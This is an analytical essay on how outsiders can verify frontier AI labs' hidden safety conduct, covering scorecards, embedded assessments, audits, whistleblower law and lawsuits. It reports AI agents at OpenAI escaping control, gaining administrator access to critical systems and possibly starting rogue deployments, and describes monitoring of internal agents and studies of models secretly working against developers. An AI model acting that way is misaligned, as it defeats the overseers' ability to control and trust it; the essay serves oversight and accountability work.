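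A worker who dislikes risk will want higher pay to accept this uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that some known formula is better if the worker hardly minds risk, if the employer knows as much as the worker about which task is easier, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort. AI labs seem to meet two of the conditions for keeping them uncertain about the formula. They know much better than outsiders which safety work is easier, and balance matters because a thief needs only one weak point. It is less clear whether they dislike risk. A lab that recruits on its reputation probably does, but leaders used to making enormous bets might gamble on which questions will be asked.

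A further difficulty is that the employer in this model can measure both tasks. If an evaluator picks at random from a lab's published policies, the lab will polish them all. The unpredictable questions need to be about hidden conduct, and the lab has to answer them with records.

For example, an evaluator could publish 20 questions about internal use, security and executive decisions, and draw five of them by public lottery each year. A lab that neglected the subjects of four questions would have a 72 percent chance of facing at least one of those questions in any year, and 92 percent over two years. The lottery would also protect the evaluator from accusations of choosing questions to embarrass a particular lab. Some questions could ask about a random date in the past, such as what share of internal use the lab monitored on 14 March. The lab could not have prepared for that date, unlike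 a county that has a calendar of monitoring days. It could still lie or refuse to answer, but a refusal would count as a gap.

Changing the questions makes it harder to track a lab over time. The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can see which practices have improved. An evaluator could keep most questions the same and choose the rest at random.

### Grading the evidence separately

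Readers can't tell from a single score whether a lab did badly or revealed little, but they can if one score covers conduct and another covers how many conditions have evidence. Lab A would get 0.90 for conduct, with evidence on six conditions out of ten, and Lab B would get 0.66, with evidence on all ten.

The second grade should reflect the quality of the evidence as well as the amount. For example, outsiders might be able to confirm Lab B's first six scores but have only the company's word for the other four. If the evaluator gives no credit for unconfirmed claims, Lab B's total falls to 0.42, below Lab A's 0.54, and Lab B gains nothing by being open. With half credit for those four scores, the labs tie at 0.54. Some credit seems fair because insiders can contradict a specific claim, which they can't do if the lab says nothing, but full credit would tempt labs to exaggerate.

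Journalists and job applicants may remember only a lab's grade for conduct, so an evaluator could cap that grade. For instance, no lab would get more than a C until someone independent had confirmed how it protects its weights and supervises internal use. The cap would be crude, but labs would know what they had to do to raise their grade.

### Justified secrecy and permanent suspicion

Labs could object that such rules penalise them for keeping secrets that protect everyone, such as where they have hidden fake model weights.

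The Acid Rain Program has a useful exception for plants with equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from their exhaust. If the operator can show that the equipment was working properly during a gap in the readings, eCFR allows a milder substitute, such as the highest recent reading taken with the equipment on. The operator still has no reading for those hours, but has other evidence that emissions were low. An evaluator could likewise accept the result of an outside attempt to steal a lab's model weights in place of a description of its defences.

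If a lab offers no evidence that outsiders can check, a good reason for secrecy shouldn't earn it any marks, because a lab with poor security has the same reason. If every lab has to keep the same thing secret, giving them all zero for it lowers every score but doesn't change the ranking.

A more troubling objection is that suspicion can become impossible to refute. If critics treat silence as guilt and disclosure as public relations, nothing a lab does can improve their opinion of it. Some critics probably reason this way. An evaluator can avoid this by stating in advance what evidence would fill each gap and how much credit it would earn, and by dropping any criterion for which they can't think of evidence that would raise a lab's score.

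The list of conditions also has to stay fixed for a while. If a lab scores 0.9 on each of ten conditions, its average drops to 0.6 when a critic adds five more that the lab has had no chance to answer. A frank answer should never score worse than a missing one. Under worst-case imputation, OpenAI's admission to the Future of Life Institute about the timing of its outside tests would have scored no worse than the missing answers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

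### Failed, open or waived

Averages are useful for comparing labs, but a lab passes a legitimacy test only if it meets every condition. When outsiders can't confirm that a lab has met a condition, an evaluator can count the condition as failed, leave it open or waive it.

If scorers waived a condition whenever a lab showed no evidence about it, a lab could escape any condition by withholding the evidence. A waiver makes sense only when the condition doesn't apply, for instance because the lab has no internal model capable enough to be dangerous, and outsiders would need evidence of that too.

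Counting the condition as failed is too harsh, because a lab may have excellent security that nobody outside has had a chance to examine. It also treats that lab like one that investigators have caught leaving its weights unprotected.

When outsiders can't tell whether a lab meets a condition, leaving the condition open is more accurate than marking it failed. But the lab still hasn't shown that its work is justified, so evaluators shouldn't endorse it. Unlike a lab that has failed and needs to change what it does, this lab may only need to provide evidence.

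This puts the burden of proof on the lab, which seems right, because the lab has the records and other people bear much of the risk. Defenders of the labs could reply that withholding approval is also risky, because if it weakens a careful lab, a careless rival may take its place.

How much this matters depends on how bad each mistake would be. At 75 percent confidence, endorsing a lab makes sense only if wrongly endorsing an inadequate lab is less than three times as bad as wrongly rejecting an adequate one. At 53 percent, wrongly endorsing can be at most slightly worse. Someone who thinks an inadequate lab could cause a catastrophe will consider wrongly endorsing one far more than three times as bad, and shouldn't endorse any lab on the basis of a pass like this. Someone who is more afraid of the lab's rivals will put the ratio lower, but needs reason to believe that the lab is more careful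 than they are, which again depends largely on conduct that outsiders can't see.

A condition shouldn't stay open forever if the lab could easily close it. If an evaluator has asked a clear question, and the lab knows the answer and could publish it easily and safely, Grossman's reasoning applies almost fully. If the lab still hasn't answered after, say, a year, the evaluator can reasonably count the condition as failed. If the lab can't publish the evidence safely, the condition should stay open until someone independent has checked inside the lab.

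## Giving outside assessors access to the company

In an embedded assessment, independent assessors work inside a lab, usually in its offices, with roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

If a lab says it monitors how its staff use AI models, outsiders without access can only decide whether to believe it. An assessor with access can check the claim against the lab's records by picking a few hours from last month, looking up whether the monitors covered them, and finding out who read any warnings and what that person did next. The assessor can also ask for more information. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked from OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, they asked how the company had put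 together the data they were reading and requested a fuller set of records.

Access can fail in several ways. If managers choose which hours the assessor examines, they can choose ones that make the lab look good. If the assessor is allowed to see everything but publish nothing, the lab may improve, but outsiders have no more evidence than before. Assessors also can't ask to see a system they have never heard of, so they need to talk to ordinary staff as well as read what the lab hands over.

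### Levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's claims and a broader look at the company's risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. AAL-4 is the only level at which auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

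A lab could therefore pass an AAL-2 audit after misleading its auditors, though this would be risky because employees could expose the lie. For now, audits are probably better at finding neglect and honest mistakes than fraud. That is still useful, because the incidents of summer 2026 looked more like neglect than fraud.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when they no longer hold. A finding about how well a lab supervises a model can become outdated within days if engineers give the model new permissions. Governance and safety culture change more slowly, so auditors could review them less often.

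### Seven design choices

Embedded assessments can produce very different evidence. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a lab and its assessors have to settle. Their advice on the first, scope, focuses on agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own.

| Choice | Options | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any of the lab's systems and practices | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, and whether models behave as intended |
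| Sources | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, with the access of an employee who does similar work |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the lab likes, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access rights, handling of secrets, independence, legal protection | Agreement in advance, and a reason from the lab whenever it refuses a request |
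| Publication | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with the assessor in control of the text |
| Escalation | Nobody, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or the government | A senior employee, then the board for serious or unresolved concerns |

Under the paper's proposal, labs could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely make them look bad, and assessors would tell readers when a redaction affected their conclusions. Labs would then publish which recommendations they planned to adopt, giving outsiders something easy to check. If the same recommendation is still open after three quarterly reports, readers can see that something is wrong without understanding the lab's systems.

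Good terms in one part of an assessor's arrangement with a company can't make up for bad terms in another. An assessor might have excellent access for a year and find a serious problem, but if they can report it only to the executive responsible, it may go no further. The paper proposes eventually letting assessors take the worst unresolved cases to a government body.

### METR's report on four companies

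METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, shows how much labs will share voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' full written reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly they were progressing.

METR examined whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected this to become easier for them within months.

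The report covers the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026 rather than a particular model release, so unlike a system card, it can cover models that a lab never releases. The companies had no right to approve the public report, unlike in some of METR's earlier agreements with labs. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response.

Any company could leave the project without METR disclosing it, until the company approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether the four companies named in the report were the only ones that began. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says the companies removed some interesting supporting details but, apart from what the report notes, nothing important to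 those conclusions.

METR acknowledges that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which limits the report's use in a legitimacy test. The report is good evidence that the industry had a problem, but it offers little evidence about whether one lab supervises its agents better than another.

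A reader commented that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. That seems right, at least for a voluntary project. But assessors gain some influence once people pay attention to their reports. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an outside report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development recently led to calls for new regulation.

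### The first embedded assessments

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier lab in March 2026, after an Anthropic employee suggested the collaboration. One METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents. The assessor found several previously unknown weaknesses, at least one of which would have been very hard to spot without inside knowledge of the company's systems. METR doesn't report testing what happens after a monitor raises a warning, so the assessment left that important part of monitoring unexamined as far as its account shows.

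The second took place at OpenAI in July and August, when METR and Redwood Research investigated how the company's agents had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine. At ten seconds per entry and eight hours a day, one person would need more than 400 working days to read the message board alone.

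The assessors gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. The assessors couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure, and they estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Even honest assessors with a cooperative lab can run out of time or find that the evidence no longer exists.

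These two cases show that access can reveal things public documents can't. But outsiders can't judge from either one how well the lab as a whole manages its internal use of AI, since one covered part of a single system and the other was an investigation of a single accident.

### OpenAI's agreements and Altman's pledge

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to ongoing embedded assessments, whether or not other labs did the same. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication.

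The agreements followed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. They involve four organisations:

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
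| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, and the quality of its monitors | Free choice of priorities within that run; only a preliminary agreement on the monitors |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, nothing public about models used only internally |

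This is less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance.

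That last condition weakens one of the main advantages of being inside the company, which is that staff can tell assessors what to look for. Staff may not want the company to know who did so, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

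OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. These are good reasons not to dismiss the programme, but they are also promises that outsiders can't check yet.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI has chosen credible partners. He also thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI didn't mention when it announced them. He thinks Goodfire's work looks like a contractor's, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. A company can give a lab excellent technical help without being well placed to judge it publicly.

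The restriction on Transluce matters most for conduct that outsiders can't see. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about it. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which otherwise depends heavily on OpenAI's managers for information. So the assessment could help the committee do its job better without the public learning anything more about internal models.

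The assessors have negotiated the right to explain these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. An evaluator scoring OpenAI could count each refusal as a gap, like an unanswered survey question. By 5 December, Transluce's six weeks had barely begun, so outsiders could judge the terms but not the results.

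### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

Outside audits of AI companies may soon be normal, at least as a stated commitment. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of control: safeguards on its models, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives information from the other three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. He also said AI companies should police themselves.

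The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed:

| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
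| Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit against. The committee's first review meeting could come only a month after the auditor starts, so the directors may have to rely mostly on what managers tell them. The companies "will aim" to hold that meeting, which is weaker than a promise, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

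Outsiders will easily be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but the accord doesn't define who qualifies as one. Having an external auditor could therefore soon be as uninformative as having a safety framework. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't explain what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A lab could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter standards, but her examples are realistic.

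Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 under its law SB 315, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A lab can't quietly leave the audits when the findings are bad. But the audit checks whether the company complies with a section of the law that includes the duty to publish a safety framework. If the framework promises little, an auditor may have little to test. The law could give labs a reason to replace precise promises with vague ones, which are harder to break.

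### Why inspectors should choose at random

Assessors can't examine everything, so a lab's incentives depend on which areas they choose to examine. In this invented example, a lab has eight areas of hidden work. It gains 10, in whatever units it cares about, by cutting a corner in one area, and loses 100 if it gets caught. If the chance of getting caught is p, the lab gains 10 and loses 100p on average, so it does better by behaving well only if p is greater than 10 percent.

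Suppose the assessors have time to inspect two of the eight areas. If they announce which two in advance, the lab can behave well there and cut corners in the other six, gaining 60 at no risk. If they pick the two at random on arrival, each area has a 25 percent chance of inspection, which is more than enough to deter the lab. If inspectors catch only half of the problems in the areas they visit, the chance of catching a problem in any given area falls to 12.5 percent, which is barely enough. If they catch less than 40 percent, the lab can again expect to gain by cutting corners.

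This assumes the lab always suffers the full penalty. Silent exit lets the lab avoid most of it by withdrawing when the assessor finds something. Perhaps it then loses only 20, for wasted staff time and an annoyed assessor.

| After the inspectors find a problem | Cost to the lab | Average cost at a 12.5 percent chance | Does a gain of 10 make it worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They publish it | 100 | 12.5 | No |
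| The lab gets half of such findings redacted | 50 on average | 6.25 | Yes |
| The lab leaves silently | 20 | 2.5 | Yes |
| The lab leaves, and the assessors announce it | 90 | 11.25 | No |

If a lab can leave an assessment without anyone noticing, inspectors would need a better than 50 percent chance of catching each cut corner. Drawing two of eight areas to inspect gives them at most a 25 percent chance, even if they never miss anything. Better inspectors therefore can't solve the problem, but announcing the assessment publicly might. At a 12.5 percent chance of getting caught, the lab has to lose more than 80 by leaving, so people would have to treat a withdrawal almost as seriously as a bad report. Transluce and Apollo both announced their assessments publicly at the start, which makes it hard for OpenAI to end one unnoticed.

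The penalty also has to depend on how much the lab did wrong. Suppose the public reacts as strongly to one failing as to several, so the lab loses 100 in either case. A lab that neglects all eight areas gains 80. Inspectors visit two of them and have an even chance of missing the problem in each, so they catch at least one problem three times out of four. The average loss is 75, so neglecting every area benefits the lab even though neglecting only one doesn't. One solution is to inspect more areas as soon as the first problem turns up, and to publish how many failed.

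Nobody knows the real gains and penalties, and a lab's leaders may care about safety for its own sake. But the example shows why assessors should settle the conditions for leaving and redacting before negotiating how many days they get on site.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Random inspection is of little use if the inspectors report what the company wants to hear. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the client.

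The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles, when 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, especially those that had polluted most.

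This experiment is some of the best evidence that an audit's design can change hidden conduct, because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. But they changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or repeating the measurements mattered most.

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce includes only part of this remedy:

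| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A random draw | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | Hardly anyone | A second team, on a random sample | Nobody outside, under the published terms |

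An assessor that refuses a fee has one less reason to please the lab, but it still needs access next year. METR's admissions about its own report suggest that this need can influence even an honest, well-known assessor. A lab in a voluntary programme can stop inviting an auditor, whereas plants in Gujarat couldn't turn one away. Illinois will solve that part of the problem by requiring developers to "retain" an auditor, but the wording suggests that developers will choose their own, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

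Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI. Few organisations can audit AI labs, and some are so specialised that a lab could be assigned one without the right expertise. Checking the auditors' work would also be harder. A second team can repeat a pollution reading, but two teams may reasonably disagree about whether a lab's supervision is adequate. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms to stop labs from choosing whichever auditor is most lenient. They also suggest a nonprofit body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. This body could reexamine a sample of each auditor's conclusions and publish how often it disagreed.

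### Secrets, legal risk and cost

Labs have reason to be cautious, because an assessor in the office may overhear unrelated research and will remember it after leaving. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, giving them company computers, keeping them away from unrelated work and checking what they take out of the building. Assessors could also agree not to join a competitor for a while. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With a rule like that, an assessor might be less of a risk to a lab's secrets than an employee who can leave for a competitor.

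Inviting assessors in can also be safer than sending them material. Remote testers need login details, which a hacker could steal if the testers' organisation has weaker security than the lab. A locked room at the lab is probably the best place for an assessor to see something as sensitive as the defences around model weights.

Legal risk is harder to remove. An American court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a lab's opponents in court could demand an assessor's notes in the same way. As long as assessments are voluntary, a lab can avoid creating such evidence against itself by refusing to be assessed. The paper says labs will largely have to accept this risk, and suggests checks for factual accuracy, a right of reply and protective court orders. It also mentions clauses that would let a lab withdraw before publication. These clauses would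 reduce the legal risk but bring back the silent exit problem, unless the assessors could announce the withdrawal.

Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. The $400,000 for reading the Hugging Face transcripts is a lot for a nonprofit but very little for OpenAI, which said the attack had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Staff time matters more, because setting up an assessment takes engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers away from other work. Even an assessment of hidden conduct can therefore leave staff less time for the work being assessed. Standard contracts and a single contact person would help, and a lab could reuse some of the evidence in its reports to regulators. The shortage of assessors may last longer, because an assessor who spends four months inside OpenAI can't work anywhere else during that time.

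### Whether audits only move the boundary

A lab might shift its effort to whatever assessors examine, as it might with a scorecard. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with monitoring, limits on agents and model behaviour, and leaving security for model weights until later. A lab with a fixed number of security engineers could then get an excellent report by moving them from protecting its weights to improving the limits on its agents.

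This can happen even when the audit does good overall. Suppose each of the eight areas in the earlier example deserves 4 out of 10, and assessors announce that they will examine two of them. The lab raises those two to 8 by letting the other six fall to 3. The total goes up from 32 to 34. But if a thief or a rogue agent needs only one weak area, the lab has become less safe, because its weakest areas have gone from 4 to 3.

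The comparison with scorecards has limits, because a scorecard covers a fixed list and an assessor can follow a lead from one area into another. If assessors choose their subjects at random, or can extend the scope when they find something, the lab doesn't know which work it can safely neglect. OpenAI's four agreements do less to prevent such neglect than they could, since the company knew each assessor's subject in advance. METR has the most freedom because it sets its own priorities, but only within one training run.

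Assessors may also see more than they are allowed to publish. Giving them more access without letting them publish more still affects the lab's incentives if the findings reach people with power over it, such as directors who can delay a release. But it doesn't help outsiders decide whether to endorse the lab. One published sentence saying whether Transluce's conclusions about an internal model were better or worse than those about the released models would help them more than its full, unpublished report on that model.

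Outsiders who rely on assessors also have to judge the assessors, but this is easier than judging a lab. An assessor can publish its contract, its funding and every request the lab refused, and doing so won't help an attacker or a competitor. It will also build a track record. If a lab has a serious accident in an area that an assessor approved three months earlier, people can ask what the assessor examined and why it missed the problem, and give its next report less weight if the answer is poor.

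## Evidence from employees, courts and regulators

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may dispute the count or define such incidents differently in public. If the figures are right, someone who had read everything the company published would have known of at most about a third of the incidents.

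Even an embedded assessor usually works within limits the lab has agreed to. Employees, hacked companies and state investigators can contradict the lab's public record by revealing things it would have left out.

The chance that an employee, a victim or an investigator will expose a problem also makes it riskier for a lab to make itself look better than it is. In the earlier inspection example, a lab gained 10 by cutting a corner and lost 100 if caught, so a risk above 10 percent was enough to deter it. Suppose each of the three has a 5 percent chance of exposing the problem. None of them would deter the lab alone, but if the chances are independent, the lab faces a combined risk of about 14 percent. The real figure would be somewhat lower because the chances overlap, since a leak often starts an investigation.

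### Which employees California protects

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" for certain reports (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Covered employees are those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. A product engineer who notices that nobody reads the monitors' warnings might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report breaches of SB 53.

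A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, which require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

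A precise framework gives staff more protection than a vague one. If a lab has promised to monitor all internal use of its models, an employee who knows that it monitors only half of it can report a clear breach. If the lab has promised "appropriate" monitoring, the employee has to argue about what is appropriate.

Employees who sue over retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and send them monthly updates. Every quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This could give directors some safety information that managers haven't selected.

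But the law protects reports only to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. It doesn't mention journalists, scorecards or outside assessors. Employee reports held by the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the public will get only anonymised totals in an annual report. The protections may help officials a great deal but leave people who judge labs from outside hardly better informed.

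### Agreements not to speak

A confidentiality agreement forbids people from revealing a company's information, which is reasonable for secrets such as the design of a model. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism that reveals nothing secret.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the agreement. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released most former staff from the promise.

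Before Piper's report, outsiders couldn't tell whether former OpenAI employees were silent because they were content or because they had signed an agreement not to criticize the company. Anyone who took the lack of criticism as a good sign didn't know that it was partly due to a contract.

SB 53 bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it doesn't forbid non-disparagement agreements in general. A researcher might therefore be free to warn the attorney general about a danger but not to tell the Future of Life Institute. Evaluators should ask each lab for its standard exit agreement and whether it has released people from older versions. A lab can publish the agreement without revealing anything about its models.

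### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quotes OpenAI as saying that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose specific reasons.

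The researchers' account is more detailed. Korbak says the company told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while Korbak was working on it. Wang says the company objected to her access to an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

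The three have an interest in defending themselves, but they made claims that OpenAI's records could disprove. For example, an assessor could look up Wang's requests to the IT department. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to discuss individual employees in public, but outsiders then can't test its account. The evidence so far doesn't establish that OpenAI punished anyone for safety work.

Staff may become more cautious whichever account is true, because they know that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR lost that job, and they don't know exactly what he did wrong, if anything. SB 53 would probably not protect someone in his position for what they told METR, because outside assessors aren't among the recipients it lists. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if the company was right to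 dismiss them.

If staff become more cautious, their silence is less reassuring. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab has a serious hidden problem, and a 60 percent chance that an employee would speak up about such a problem within a year. After a year of silence, the evaluator should lower the chance of a problem to about 29 percent. If fear makes employees less likely to speak up, so that the 60 percent chance falls to 20 percent, the evaluator should lower the chance of a problem only to about 44 percent.

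### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Investigators can demand documents that a company hasn't volunteered, but the company can still resist. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state may therefore have seen less through its subpoenas than METR did in six days at OpenAI's offices.

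The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint describes further attacks, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. These are allegations, and prosecutors choose the facts that help their case.

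The state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company, for every violation it can prove, so the penalty for a misleading safety claim would depend on how a court counts violations. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly deter OpenAI. If it instead counted a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

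The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites what a person familiar with the investigation told Axios, that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards.

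With both kinds of document, the FTC can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time, which few outsiders could do. But the agency normally keeps such files confidential unless it brings a case, and an investigation that ends without one might mean either that the companies did nothing wrong or that the agency couldn't prove they did.

Private lawsuits can incidentally reveal hidden conduct. Musk's case against OpenAI was about the company's change from a nonprofit, but it produced Kolter's testimony that the safety committee had twice asked for a delay. The public knows this because a rich former co-founder sued. Nobody has brought a similar suit against Google DeepMind, so readers can infer little about how its executives make decisions from the lack of such testimony.

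### Securities filings

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe its business and risks in a registration statement. Buyers can sue the company over an important false statement or omission in that document, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them.

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, October 2026). Amodei had already made a similar claim, but investors can hold Anthropic liable for the version in the filing. Evaluators should therefore generally give a claim more weight when it appears in a filing than when it is made in an interview.

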